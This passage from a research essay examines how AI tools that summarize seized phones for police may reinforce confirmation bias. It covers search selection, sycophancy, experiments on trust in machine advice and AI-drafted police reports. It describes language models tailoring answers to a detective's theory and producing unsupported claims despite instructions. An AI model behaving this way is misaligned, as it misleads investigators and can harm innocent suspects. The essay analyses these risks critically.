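One candidate could not have committed the robbery because he was in prison that day, yet participants rated him about the same as the man from the Coast Guard and picked him about as often. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some people noticed that he had been in prison but not when. This is quite possible, as only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six simple statements about the candidates were true. Exonerating evidence on a phone also often depends on dates and times, which a detective skimming a summary could miss just as easily.

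None of the participants were professional examiners, though many real users also have little training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report that found untrained users at seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000 facial recognition searches. Professionals tend to make more cautious decisions than novices, which would protect some innocent people. But misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally in the only study Stewart and Kukucka know of that directly compared how easily forensic experts and novices are biased.

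Curley and colleagues studied a related situation with 195 people recruited online. Participants watched 36 short videos of someone walking down a corridor. For some videos, they then read a statement that another person, supposedly with exceptional face recognition skills, had or had not matched the video to a target face. They saw the target face and judged for themselves whether it matched. When the statement correctly claimed a match, participants were more accurate, more confident and quicker.

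Outside information can help when it is correct, and withholding it removes that help. Stewart and Kukucka could not detect this benefit because the real perpetrator was never among their candidates. In Curley and colleagues' experiment, participants who were better at recognising faces were no less open to influence, though only one scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, someone with an exceptional ability to recognise faces.

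Curley and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Invented verdicts attributed to a face recognition algorithm influenced their answers, even though the researchers had told them to disregard those verdicts. Invented verdicts attributed to another person also influenced their answers. At least some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to go along with an answer already given.

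### Why a second finding can repeat the first

Some forensic scientists defend using context because they think it makes decisions more accurate. If the suspect has confessed, two similar fingerprints are probably both his, so an examiner who knows about the confession will be right more often. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls this a persistent counterargument and credits Bill Thompson with an answer to it.

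In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value*, Thompson models an examiner's decision as a threshold. Prints from the same finger generally look more alike than prints from different fingers, but the ranges overlap, so the examiner has to decide how much similarity is enough to declare a match. An examiner who already suspects the defendant may accept less similarity, which catches more true matches but also produces more false ones. Thompson fitted the model to data from a large study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy and found that lowering the threshold even slightly can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

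A court also needs each piece of evidence to add new information. In Dror's example, a DNA examiner knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, and this changes how the examiner reads an ambiguous DNA mixture. The court then hears from both the eyewitness and the examiner, whose conclusion partly reflects the identification, so it unknowingly counts the identification twice.

He distinguishes two ways this spreads. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several people, as when the crime scene investigator, the fingerprint examiner and the pathologist all hear that the suspect has a criminal record. In a bias snowball, each person who is influenced adds something that influences the next. If the fingerprint examiner hears about both the eyewitness and the DNA result, she has two apparent reasons to expect a match, although the DNA result partly depends on the eyewitness.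 People later in the process can also influence those earlier in it, for instance when a prosecutor asks an examiner to reword a report.

Criminal justice relies on a series of checks, so a laboratory, a prosecutor or a jury may catch a mistake by the police. Dror compares these checks to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident research. Every slice has holes, but an error gets through only if the holes line up. They are much more likely to line up if each person already knows what the last one concluded. In April 2024 an Oregon court applied similar reasoning to a firearms case. It barred the state from presenting evidence that a second examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions before starting.

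The first finding can also change what witnesses say. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes experiments in which eyewitnesses heard that a suspect had confessed and often changed their identification to match the confession. In another experiment, witnesses who had supported an innocent suspect's alibi withdrew their support after hearing that he had confessed. An investigator who then counts the witnesses will find fewer supporting the suspect because of the confession.

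A machine summary could start the same process. Suppose a detective suspects a man called Adam of carrying drugs. According to the summary of his phone, Adam agreed to collect "the package" on Thursday. The package was a pram his sister had bought online, but she explained this in a different thread, which the model did not connect to the first. The detective reads only the summary and asks Adam what he collected on Thursday. Adam doesn't remember and says he collected nothing. The detective tells him that his own messages prove otherwise, and Adam says he might have picked something up for somebody.

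The police report states that Adam denied the collection and then admitted it. A prosecutor now has a summary that describes a collection, and also an interview that seems to confirm it. But an innocent man who had forgotten about a pram could easily have given the same answers, so the interview adds almost no evidence. It would have added more if Adam had volunteered a checkable detail that nobody had mentioned to him, such as the address where police later found drugs.

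Suppose the prosecutor starts with odds of 1 to 10 that Adam is a courier, a probability of about 9 percent. She thinks the message in the summary is five times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and she thinks the same of his answers. If she treats the two as independent, she multiplies the odds by 25 and gets a probability of 71 percent. If innocent people in Adam's position would give the same answers as often as guilty people, she should multiply by five only once, which gives 33 percent. If she opened both threads and found the pram, she would have little reason to raise the odds at all.

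So far the snowball is small. A false reading of one message led to a damaging interview, and the prosecutor has both. It could grow if someone adds the interview report to the case file and asks the model for a new summary. The new summary may state that Adam admitted collecting the package, and a detective who joins the case later would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

### How a narrative differs from a score

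Stewart and Kukucka suggest that narrative information may bias people more than numbers do, which would explain why the histories in their experiment changed whom people picked and the confidence scores did not. A machine summary is a narrative that gives reasons, so if they are right, experiments with scores underestimate the risk from summaries.

Stewart and Kukucka's own data support this only weakly. The history task showed only Black men's faces and the score task only White men's, and 69 percent of the participants were White. People find it harder to identify faces of another race, and harder judgments are more open to bias, so Stewart and Kukucka offer this as another explanation. The two tasks also differed in content. A record of similar crimes is suggestive in any format, and a score of 84 is still fairly high. A fair test would present the same information once as a number and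 once as a story.

There are other reasons to expect a narrative to do more harm than a score. An examiner given a score of 98 still has to decide what makes two faces alike, but a detective reading a summary is given an interpretation of an odd phrase or a joke and can be primed by it. Stewart and Kukucka note that context has affected judgments of difficult fingerprints and incomplete bite marks more than judgments of clear ones. Private messages between people who know each other well are often at least as ambiguous as those difficult prints and marks.

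Participants in the face experiment could also reach the raw material much more easily than a detective can, because they had both photographs in front of them. A detective has to leave the summary and find the right thread, and may have to read several days of conversation to understand it.

On the other hand, a detective can check a false sentence in a summary against the message it refers to, but nobody can tell that a score of 98 is wrong just by looking at it. Unlike a score, a good summary could also include an alibi or a detail like the pram.

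Detectives also need more context than fingerprint examiners do. A laboratory can keep a confession from fingerprint examiners because they can do their work without it, but detectives have to combine all the evidence, and a summary of the suspect's messages is relevant to their work. Sunde made a similar point about digital forensics, telling Forensic Focus that it is hard to say in general which information is irrelevant and that an examiner who starts with too little context might as well be walking into a library. Sequential unmasking tries to solve this problem by delaying the summary instead of withholding it.

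Detectives are also less likely than digital specialists to understand the technical limits of what they are reading. In *A Ronin Without a Master*, a study of police views on digital evidence in England and Wales, officers describe receiving extracted data on a USB stick and having to interpret it themselves. One participant called it a "data dump to people who don't understand what it means". A summary would help these officers more than it would help Sunde and Dror's examiners, but the officers are probably less likely to notice what is wrong with it.

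No one seems to have published an experiment that varies what the software shows a digital examiner while keeping the device the same. Uppsala University's *Digital evidence* describes a project that plans scenario-based experiments on whether software influences examiners' actions and decisions. In the research on fingerprint lists, people spent more time on the candidates that the machine seemed to have ranked first. Until the digital experiments have results, this is probably the safest finding to apply to detectives, because it does not depend on whether a narrative is more persuasive than a number. A fingerprint examiner can still work through the rest of a candidate list, but a detective who has an afternoon to review several years of messages may never reach the ones that the software ranked low.

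## Police tools that summarize seized phones, and how they select messages

Several companies now sell police software that ranks the contents of a phone and summarizes the findings. Most public information about these products comes from the companies or from officers trying them out, and it covers the time saved in much more detail than anything the software missed.

### What the products do

The Israeli company Cellebrite makes phone extraction software that police use around the world. 404 Media's *Cellebrite Is Using AI to Summarize Chat Logs and Audio* reported that the company had also begun to summarize the extracted messages. Cellebrite's (2025) press release announcing the feature quoted a detective from Susquehanna Township, Pennsylvania, who had piloted it and said it gave his department "immediate insights" into a large criminal network.

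Cellebrite began selling a newer product, Guardian Investigate, worldwide in March 2026. According to Cellebrite (2026), investigators can use it to ask questions about their evidence, find links and build timelines across files. Cellebrite's product page, *Guardian*, lists chat summaries in every package, but only the packages with Guardian Investigate let investigators ask questions across a whole case and include "courtroom-ready case narrative generation".

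Four competitors sell similar tools. The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* describes TimePilot and Truleo, Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* covers Closure, and The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* covers Longeye. The features in this table are based mostly on the makers' own claims.

| Tool | What it offers | Reported use |
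|---|---|---|
| Guardian Investigate (Cellebrite) | Chat summaries, questions across a case, timelines, case narratives | Available worldwide since March 2026 |
| TimePilot (Tranquility AI) | Summaries, questions, timelines, suggested leads | At least a dozen US agencies |
| Analyst (Truleo) | Summaries, automated reports, questions about a case | Hundreds of police departments, by the company's count |
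| Longeye | Questions across a case, timelines, maps, drafts of warrants and affidavits | 35 US agencies, in the early stages of adoption |
| Closure | Phone analysis, timelines, searches for admissions of guilt, alternative theories | Anchorage police, on a five-year contract worth $375,000 |

A detective types a question or phrase and gets an answer drawn from the case file. Max Dorsey, a South Carolina sheriff who uses TimePilot on a conspiracy case, told The Record that he always checks its answers against the source evidence. An Oklahoma City detective told The Indiana Lawyer that Longeye had cut the time she spent monitoring murder suspects' jail calls from about 20 hours a week to less than five. The Brazoria County Sheriff's Office in Texas claims that Guardian Investigate summarized a device with 200,000 text messages in a fraction of the time a person would need. But Computer Weekly's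 *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones* notes that the sheriff's office wrote this testimonial for Cellebrite, and the county also belongs to a Cellebrite programme for partners who help design the product.

Most of the makers say users can trace the output back to the original evidence. Longeye attaches a citation and a link to every piece of analysis. *Get Closure for Your Agency*, a page from the reseller Carahsoft, says Closure's timelines link to the raw evidence. Closure's chief executive told Axios that such tools should require users to return to the original evidence every time. Tranquility AI's *The Future of Investigations Powered by AI* advertises a timeline "with automated correlation to source materials". Cellebrite says analysts can review the evidence behind an answer.

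These links address much of an objection that Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union made to 404 Media, that people often can't trace where an AI's conclusion came from. But the links have to be correct, and in the Android test by Das and colleagues, one model supplied no valid citations. The researchers warn that a bad reference may give a real item the wrong identifier or cite evidence that isn't in the file. A detective could fix a wrong identifier fairly easily, but in the second case the claim would have no support.

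Peter Sommer, a forensic expert, told Computer Weekly that once AI has pointed people in the right direction, they have to go back and check the original data manually. If detectives take the time, this can catch false sentences in a summary, but not omissions.

### From the detective's question to the summary

Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers gave The Record an example of how this can go wrong. A detective has a theory of who committed the crime that involves a gun, a red sweatshirt and a blue car, so he asks the software to find all three. "Maybe what you're missing is something else," Musa said, meaning something other than the items he searched for.

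A detective's theory can influence which messages the tool selects by shaping the question the detective asks. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on how beliefs affect searches, with 9,906 participants who were not detectives. In one experiment, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term to learn more. Those who thought it was healthy tended to write terms that leaned towards benefits (a correlation of 0.34), yet only 8 percent said they had wanted to confirm their belief.

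The effect was weaker when the researchers chose the topics. Correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, and on most topics fewer than a quarter of the search terms leaned one way. Detectives' questions probably lean more often, because their job is to look for evidence of a particular offence.

The search then favours whatever resembles the question. The companies publish little about how their searches work, but in a common design the software cuts the material into passages, scores how similar each one is to the question, and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the language model. In Musa's example, a photograph of a red sweatshirt would score high. If the suspect had also texted his mother that his bus had broken down in another town, that message could clear him, but it would score low because it has nothing to do with guns, clothes or blue cars.

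That difference is likely to be common, because incriminating messages are often about the offence, whereas exonerating evidence can be about anything that puts the suspect elsewhere or gives an odd phrase an innocent meaning. There are exceptions, such as a message that calls off a drug deal. It uses much the same words as one that arranges the deal, so a search for the deal should find both.

Software can also preselect material before a detective asks anything. Guardian Investigate flags unusual behaviour, such as two people in regular contact who suddenly stop calling each other, or someone who switches a phone to airplane mode. But people also stop calling after a quarrel, and use airplane mode on flights. Carahsoft's list of Closure's standard features includes finding admissions of guilt in jail calls, but no matching search for alibis. In its sales sheet *Guardian Investigate* (2026),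 Cellebrite promises to help agencies prioritize "the information needed to advance cases", which would not include the message about the bus.

One-sided results change what people believe. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google with one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their search terms. The same happened when 774 people read ChatGPT's answers instead, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

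In a follow-up, 251 people thought they were seeing the results for a particular search term, but everyone saw the same balanced results. Their beliefs did not differ, so the results mattered in the main experiments, not the wording of the question. This suggests that people use contrary evidence if a search gives it to them. Leung and Urminsky expect this to work less well on topics where people resist changing their minds. A detective with a confession may resist in this way, as the Schiedam team did.

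After the search, the model writes a connected account of whatever it received, and may do so even when there is nothing to report. Das and colleagues tested this with a second phone, an old LG device. Under their rules, nothing on the phone counted as a reportable finding, and they told the models to use only the supplied evidence and avoid unsupported interpretation. The three models still produced 65 claims. Seventeen had no factual substance, and the evidence supported only eight of the other 48. According to the researchers, the models often turned technical or contextual records into claims that went beyond the evidence. The test was deliberately extreme and used one report per model, so it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary cases. But a detective who asks what a phone shows about a robbery could easily get an answer even if the phone contains nothing relevant.

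The summary doesn't mention the messages that the search passed over, such as the one about the bus. The software may not record what the detective read, either. Guardian's log shows when someone viewed a case file, but not which messages they looked at or for how long. Cellebrite says this protects "investigative and judicial integrity", and detectives may well prefer not to have their reading monitored. But a lawyer can't later use the log to find out whether anyone saw the message about the bus.

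Longeye keeps an audit trail, but the Oklahoma City detective said that police would probably treat their use of the tool as "work product", which they would not have to disclose. The defence might then never learn what questions police asked to select the messages.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give answers that match what the user seems to want. Training is a likely cause, because developers tune models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. In *Police AI and “Sycophancy”*, Michael Dean Thompson argues that police tools will answer the question an officer asks and probably ignore evidence against what the question suggests. He thinks this would reinforce confirmation bias without anyone knowing.

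Even when preselection passes a relevant message to the model, sycophancy can affect what the model writes about it, and better search would not fix that. A model could receive the text about the broken-down bus and still leave it out, or describe it as an attempt to create an alibi, because the detective had asked how the suspect got to the scene.

In a TimePilot demonstration that uses evidence from the Boston Marathon bombing, the user asks which leads about a key suspect's travel to Russia "need to be followed up on". The question assumes that the travel mattered, so it might invite a sycophantic answer. TimePilot lists steps that investigators should have taken and gives reasons why the travel was "particularly significant". The assumption may well have been right, so the demonstration can't show whether TimePilot would identify a trip as unimportant.

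So far, there is little evidence that sycophancy affects these products. The experts who spoke to The Record had never heard of AI being used to synthesize evidence in criminal cases, and they judged TimePilot from the claims and videos on its maker's website. A simple test would be to ask the tool for evidence that a suspect was at the scene, then for evidence that he was somewhere else, and compare how it describes the same messages in each answer.

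Tranquility AI says that TimePilot finds objective facts "while actively preventing bias", but the company did not respond to The Record's requests for comment. Truleo's chief technology officer said that investigators decide how to use the summaries.

### An invented phone with 200,000 messages

A made-up example shows how much a lopsided search could matter. A suspect's phone holds 200,000 messages, of which 60 point to him and 30 point away from him, a ratio of 2 to 1. A detective asks a question based on her theory, and the search returns 80 percent of the messages that point to him and 30 percent of those that point away. She sees 48 of the first kind and 9 of the second, a ratio of about 5.3 to 1.

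Suppose she thought before the search that the odds of his guilt were 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. She treats the messages as independent. Each message that points to him multiplies the odds by 1.1, and each one that points away divides them by 1.1. In the full evidence, 30 more messages point to him than away, so the odds are 0.1 × 1.1³⁰, or about 1.74, which is a probability of 64 percent. In her selection, the difference is 39, so the odds are 0.1 × 1.1³⁹, or about 4.11, which is a probability of 80 percent.

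The table adds two comparisons. In one, the detective has no such tool and reads 2,000 messages chosen at random. In the other, someone adds a second search with a question from the opposite point of view. This search returns 30 percent of the messages that point to the suspect and 80 percent of those that point away. The two searches miss messages independently.

| What the detective sees | Pointing to him | Pointing away | Balance | Probability of guilt |
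|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the messages | 60 | 30 | 2 to 1 | 64% |
| Results of her question | 48 | 9 | 5.3 to 1 | 80% |
| 2,000 messages at random | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 to 1 | 9% |
| Results of both questions | 52 | 26 | 2 to 1 | 54% |

Judged by this phone alone, a biased tool seems better than no tool. The random reader has a balanced sample but learns almost nothing from it, and her 9 percent is much further from 64 percent than the lopsided search's 80 percent. The search also shows the detective nine messages that point away from the suspect. The random reader would have to read about 60,000 messages to find that many.

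That changes if the suspect looks innocent on the full evidence. Suppose 60 messages still point to him, but 70 point away instead of 30. A detective who read everything would put the probability of guilt at about 4 percent. A detective who used the tool, with the same question and search rates, would see 48 messages that point to him and 21 that point away, and would put it at 57 percent. Without the tool she would have stayed near 9 percent, so here it does real harm by turning a weak suspicion into a belief that he is probably guilty.

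The selection misleads her only because she doesn't know how lopsided it is. If she knew that the search found 80 percent of one kind of message and 30 percent of the other, she could work back from 48 and 21 to 60 and 70. Nobody seems to have published such rates for any of the five products, and they would probably vary with the question. If the search found both kinds at the same rate, the balance would stay at 2 to 1.

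Assuming that messages are independent is also unrealistic, because ten messages about one meeting are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. All of these probabilities are therefore probably too far from the detective's starting estimate. Exonerating evidence also does not usually come in 30 equal pieces. A single message may put the suspect in another town, and a search that finds 30 percent of such messages has a 70 percent chance of missing it.

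In the example, a second question restores the balance only because it comes from the opposite point of view. Leung and Urminsky asked people to search again without telling them what to look for, and the participants' final beliefs still followed their original ones. That experiment had only 130 participants. Prompting people beforehand to consider what the opposite search term might have shown them roughly halved the gap between people with opposite terms.

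Changing the answers themselves may be more promising. In another experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some got a reply written to be as relevant and accurate as possible, and others got one written to cover several perspectives. People who got the broader reply formed different beliefs but found it just as useful and relevant. A police tool could likewise show the strongest evidence against a detective's theory by default. Detectives might have less patience for this than people curious about ageing, but the result suggests that a tool can give balanced answers without becoming less appealing.

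### Whether the tools widen what detectives read

The best argument for these tools is that detectives already leave most of the evidence unread. In a Cellebrite survey cited by Axios, nearly 70 percent of investigators said they did not have enough time to review all the digital data in their cases. Anchorage's police chief told Axios that his department screens out some cases because it lacks the capacity to handle them. Cellebrite has a commercial interest in such figures, but officers without one describe similar problems. It is therefore fair to compare a machine's selection with partial reading or none.

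In August, Cellebrite (2026) described a year-long child abuse investigation in which Genesis, its standalone tool for querying evidence, found information that the first manual review of the suspect's device had missed. In October, Cellebrite (2026) reported a homicide case in which Genesis found a confession in two years of jail calls after manual review had missed it. Investigators at the sheriff's office in that case said the tool helped them find nearly eight times as many relevant items.

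The seller selected these success stories, and none of the five customer stories in the October release is about evidence that cleared a suspect. The claim would also be true if a tool found eight times as many incriminating messages and no more exonerating ones. The stories make it likely that the tools find things people miss, but they can't show whether the tools give a balanced view of the evidence.

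The tools may be more helpful when they look for contradictions, since that search doesn't have to start from a theory of guilt. A Cellebrite marketing director told Computer Weekly that one of Guardian Investigate's most powerful abilities is finding inconsistencies in large amounts of evidence, such as between two witness statements. Carahsoft says Closure found important contradictions in a prosecution in Placer County, California, though it says they helped secure the verdict. In the Schiedam case, software that compared the police narrative with the full statements might have caught that the witness's remark about the bicycle lock was missing. But software can't stop detectives from explaining contradictions away, as the Schiedam team did with several it knew about.

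Closure can also suggest alternative theories and suspects once it has examined the evidence. This is the only feature in these reports aimed directly at tunnel vision. The police chief in Anchorage said the process helps detectives "tighten up loose ends" before trial and reduces surprises in court, which could mean testing the theory or preparing answers to the defence. The suggestions may not reduce confirmation bias, since O'Brien found that merely listing alternatives did not. They may also come too late if the detective sees them only after weeks of work on the original suspect.

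Defence lawyers can use similar software to ask the opposite question. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) describes a sexual assault case in which the defence lawyer received 40 hours of police video before the trial and AI helped to find evidence. Longeye offers public defenders a discount, and an investigator who has worked with innocence organisations is testing it. With such software, defence lawyers could ask something like the second question in the example, provided they have the full extraction and not just the items the police selected.

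Ian Adams, a former police officer who teaches criminal justice at the University of South Carolina, has evaluated one of Truleo's products and is broadly optimistic about this kind of tool. But he warned The Record about the "quiet structural problem of omission" and said the promised savings never fully materialize, because nobody can safely take shortcuts with due diligence. He thought hallucinations were unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with the many unsupported claims that Das and colleagues counted, although they tested general-purpose models and not Truleo's product.

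The omissions can also cause legal problems. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must give the defense evidence that may prove a defendant innocent or undermine a witness. Musa fears that more such evidence will go undisclosed when prosecutors rely on these tools, and that the failures will be harder to detect. Thompson asks what would count as a violation if the AI never showed the evidence to the investigator. A prosecutor who has the entire phone but has seen only 57 of its messages may not know there is anything to disclose.

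Cellebrite promises that Guardian Investigate will help teams "ensure no critical detail is missed". Researchers can test this kind of claim. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* scores a model against known answers from Cellebrite's own forensics competitions and counts both missed and false items. To detect a one-sided selection, researchers would have to measure recall, the share of known items a tool finds, separately for incriminating and exonerating messages.

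Das and colleagues found perfect recall, but they tested how well the models wrote up evidence, not how well a search would have found it. People had already reduced the public Android dataset from 361,058 records to 2,192, and the researchers gave each model all 2,192.

A better test would give detectives phones on which researchers had planted both incriminating and exonerating messages. One group would read the messages without a language model for a fixed number of hours, a second would use a tool with their own questions, and a third would use a tool that always returned evidence against their theory as well. Researchers would record which messages each detective saw, how guilty they thought the suspect was and what they proposed to do next. Some of the phones should belong to innocent suspects, because the tool did the most damage in those cases in the example. If detectives with the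 tool saw more exonerating evidence and judged innocent suspects more accurately than those without it, the benefit of wider reading would outweigh the harm from skewed selection. The harm would be greater if they saw more of that evidence but still rated innocent suspects as guiltier.

If police forces tried spot checks on real phones instead, they would probably find too little. In the original example, the search leaves nearly 200,000 messages that the detective never sees, and 21 of them, about one in 9,500, are exonerating. Someone who read 1,000 of the unseen messages at random would have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one exonerating message.

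## Police officers judging machine advice and machine-written reports

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which investigators work from a language model's summary of case evidence. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo had ChatGPT write more than 140,000 legal memos from real police reports, but they tested the model, not the prosecutors who might read its memos. The closest studies with human participants each cover only part of a detective's situation: whether people follow a machine's advice, whether they approve a report that a machine helped write, and how a false machine-written report affects memory.

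### Dutch officers and a predicted escape route

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how street-level police officers respond to advice that fits or contradicts their own judgment. About 400 Dutch officers received an online survey, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios, which gave 294 responses. The scenarios involved offenders who had just fled a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and officers had to choose one of two locations to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two locations.

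The researchers had already interviewed officers to find out which location most would favour. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, officers expect the offenders to escape by motorway in a fast car, so a location near the motorway entrance matched their judgment and the other clashed with it. Participants were randomly assigned to see a matching or clashing recommendation, with or without a one-sentence explanation. They then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

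| Recommendation | Mean trust without explanation | Mean trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clashed with officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

A match raised trust by about 0.38 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). The explanations had no significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

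Selten and colleagues concluded that the officers were prone to confirmation bias, not automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose earlier experiment found something similar with stereotypes, call this pattern selective adherence, in which people follow a machine's advice when it matches what they already believe and tend to discount it when it does not. Automation bias would lead people to follow the advice in both cases, even with contrary evidence in front of them, as many of Skitka's students did. Both biases lead officers to follow advice they already agree with, so researchers can tell the two apart only when the officer and the machine disagree.

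The Dutch results are weaker evidence against automation bias than the researchers suggest. They write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but average trust in recommendations that contradicted officers' views was still above the midpoint of the scale. The difference in trust also implies little difference in behaviour, since in the researchers' statistical model, officers with the average trust for contradictory advice would follow it about 57 percent of the time, compared with about 59 percent for matching advice. The actual gap may have been larger, because a match could affect the choice without affecting the trust rating, but the researchers do not directly compare how often officers followed each kind of advice.

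A fifth group of participants chose a location without a recommendation. The researchers left this group out because it could not test their hypotheses, but it could have shown whether clashing advice drew officers away from the location they would otherwise have picked. Without that comparison, the published results can't rule out automation bias.

The scenarios also had no correct answer. An officer who knows that robbers usually take the motorway has some reason to trust a system that also picks the motorway, so greater trust in matching advice isn't necessarily a bias. Clinical trials of wrong advice avoid this problem because the researchers know the right diagnosis.

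Selective adherence may also give way to automation bias over time. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of using highly reliable systems, whereas the officers they studied were judging an unfamiliar one. A detective who has found no mistakes in six months of summaries may stop resisting summaries that surprise her. How officers treat machine advice also depends on the police force. Selten and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Dutch police treated a predictive policing system as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from a similar system's recommendations.

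Links in a machine summary might still help even though the explanations failed, because a link to a message at least lets a detective read it. An officer who read that robbers often flee by motorway had no way to check whether these robbers had. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that a good explanation should help a user decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and that its success depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

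### When a summary agrees with a hunch

If detectives behave like the Dutch officers, they are least likely to question a summary that agrees with them. For example, a detective who believes that a man helped plan a robbery may accept a summary in which he arranged to meet the robbers at a warehouse. She would be more likely to open the message thread if the summary placed him in another town that day.

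This can make errors one-sided even if the model is unbiased. A summary might contain ten false sentences, five that support the detective's theory and five that count against it. If she checks one in five of the sentences that support her theory and four in five of those that count against it, and corrects every false sentence she checks, four false sentences remain in favour of her theory and one against it. These checking rates are invented, and Selten and colleagues measured trust, not checking, but any difference in the same direction would skew the remaining errors towards her theory.

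A tool's agreement is also weaker evidence for a detective than it was for the Dutch officers. The mock system's advice did not depend on what the officer thought, but a detective's theory may shape the question she asks a police tool, and so which messages it selects. She may then mistake its agreement for an independent opinion when it partly reflects her own.

Selective adherence can protect a suspect when a detective rightly thinks he is innocent and resists a summary that wrongly incriminates him. But it also makes it harder for a correct summary to change the mind of a detective who is wrong. Selten and colleagues make this point about AI systems that developers have carefully corrected for bias, whose recommendations will often clash with the judgment of the officers who most need them. A tool that always displayed the strongest evidence against a detective's theory would face the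 same problem. She would see the message about the broken-down bus but might still decide that the suspect had invented the story.

### A risk label that did not change verdicts

Information that fits a suspicion does not always strengthen it. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the court file may include an assessment of how likely the defendant is to reoffend, so the people deciding guilt may know this assessment before they reach a verdict. *Justice at Risk?* (2025) reports three experiments on whether this knowledge affects how people judge evidence and guilt.

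The participants were 368 Belgian students, 236 Dutch students and 75 Belgians eligible for jury service. They read about a man accused of a beating that left the victim permanently paralysed, unable to speak and with memory loss. The man said he had gone straight home after an earlier argument with the victim. The victim's girlfriend had hesitantly identified him from photographs. The researchers deliberately kept the evidence inconclusive because context tends to matter most in ambiguous cases. One version of the case contained no risk assessment, one described the defendant as low risk and one as high risk.

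Neither label affected verdicts or ratings of the evidence, although the researchers had expected the high-risk label to produce more guilty verdicts. Participants found the defendant's claim of innocence more credible if they had read that he was low risk, and those who found it more credible were more likely to acquit. Participants who read that he was high risk found the claim no less credible than those who saw no label. Perhaps people already assume that a man on trial for a violent assault is dangerous, so the label added no new information.

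These results differ from those of the simulated face searches, in which participants disproportionately picked the man with convictions for similar crimes. This may be because a risk label is a prediction, which readers may rightly see as irrelevant to who committed a past assault, whereas a conviction is a fact about what someone has done. The labels also came from a human expert or the probation service, not a machine, and no police officers or judges took part. Still, the study suggests that some damaging phrases in a case file may not bias readers. A summary that calls a suspect "high risk" may do less harm than one that wrongly says he threatened someone.

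### Supervisors who doubted the reports and approved them anyway

A detective who accepts a convenient summary might still have a supervisor who does not share her theory. The best evidence on such supervisors concerns ordinary police reports. Axon, an American body camera maker, sells Draft One, which uses a language model to draft a report from the transcript of an officer's body camera. Adams and colleagues (2026) tested whether supervisors thought these reports were better.

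The researchers recruited 92 officers with the rank of sergeant or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The officers completed 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomized trial. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), 20 of the reports had been drafted with Draft One. The researchers call the experiment triple-blind. The officers were not told which reports had involved AI, and when they guessed, they did no better than chance.

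The reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports about the same as the others overall, but lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Ian Adams, who had warned about omissions in police summaries, described the gap as a drop from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile. Yet the reviewers approved about 22 percent of the reports in each group.

The ACLU, which campaigns against these products, took the accuracy ratings to show that experienced police managers are not fooled by fluent AI writing. The approval rates are less reassuring. Reviewers doubted the AI-assisted reports as a group but were no less likely to approve one, and their doubts do little to help a suspect if the report goes forward anyway.

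But these supervisors approved just over one in five reports of either kind, so they were not approving them automatically. That rate matches earlier estimates of how often real supervisors approve a report at the first attempt. The equal approval rates are also imprecise. If the reviewers spread their evaluations evenly, only about 90 concerned AI-assisted reports, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of up to about ten percentage points.

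The accuracy result is fairly fragile. The reviewers rated six qualities, including clarity, completeness, grammar and utility. If there were no real differences and the six ratings were independent, at least one comparison would still give a p-value below 0.05 about 26 percent of the time. AI-assisted reports did score lower on all six (p = 0.031 on a sign test, which calculates how often that would happen by chance), but someone who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once, so the six low scores are weaker evidence than six independent findings. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed, which may differ from how many errors they contained.

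Completeness is the most relevant quality for detectives. Draft One works only from the transcript, so it can't report anything that nobody said aloud. On the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), former deputy police chief Christian Quinn gave the examples of a person sweating, looking around or avoiding eye contact. Quinn would use those details to explain why an officer suspected a lie. They are not reliable signs of lying, but they can still matter later, for instance if the person turns out to have been ill. Adams and colleagues found that supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less complete and approved them anyway. A supervisor who receives a detective's report on a phone's contents has a similar problem, because she can't tell from the report which messages the software passed over.

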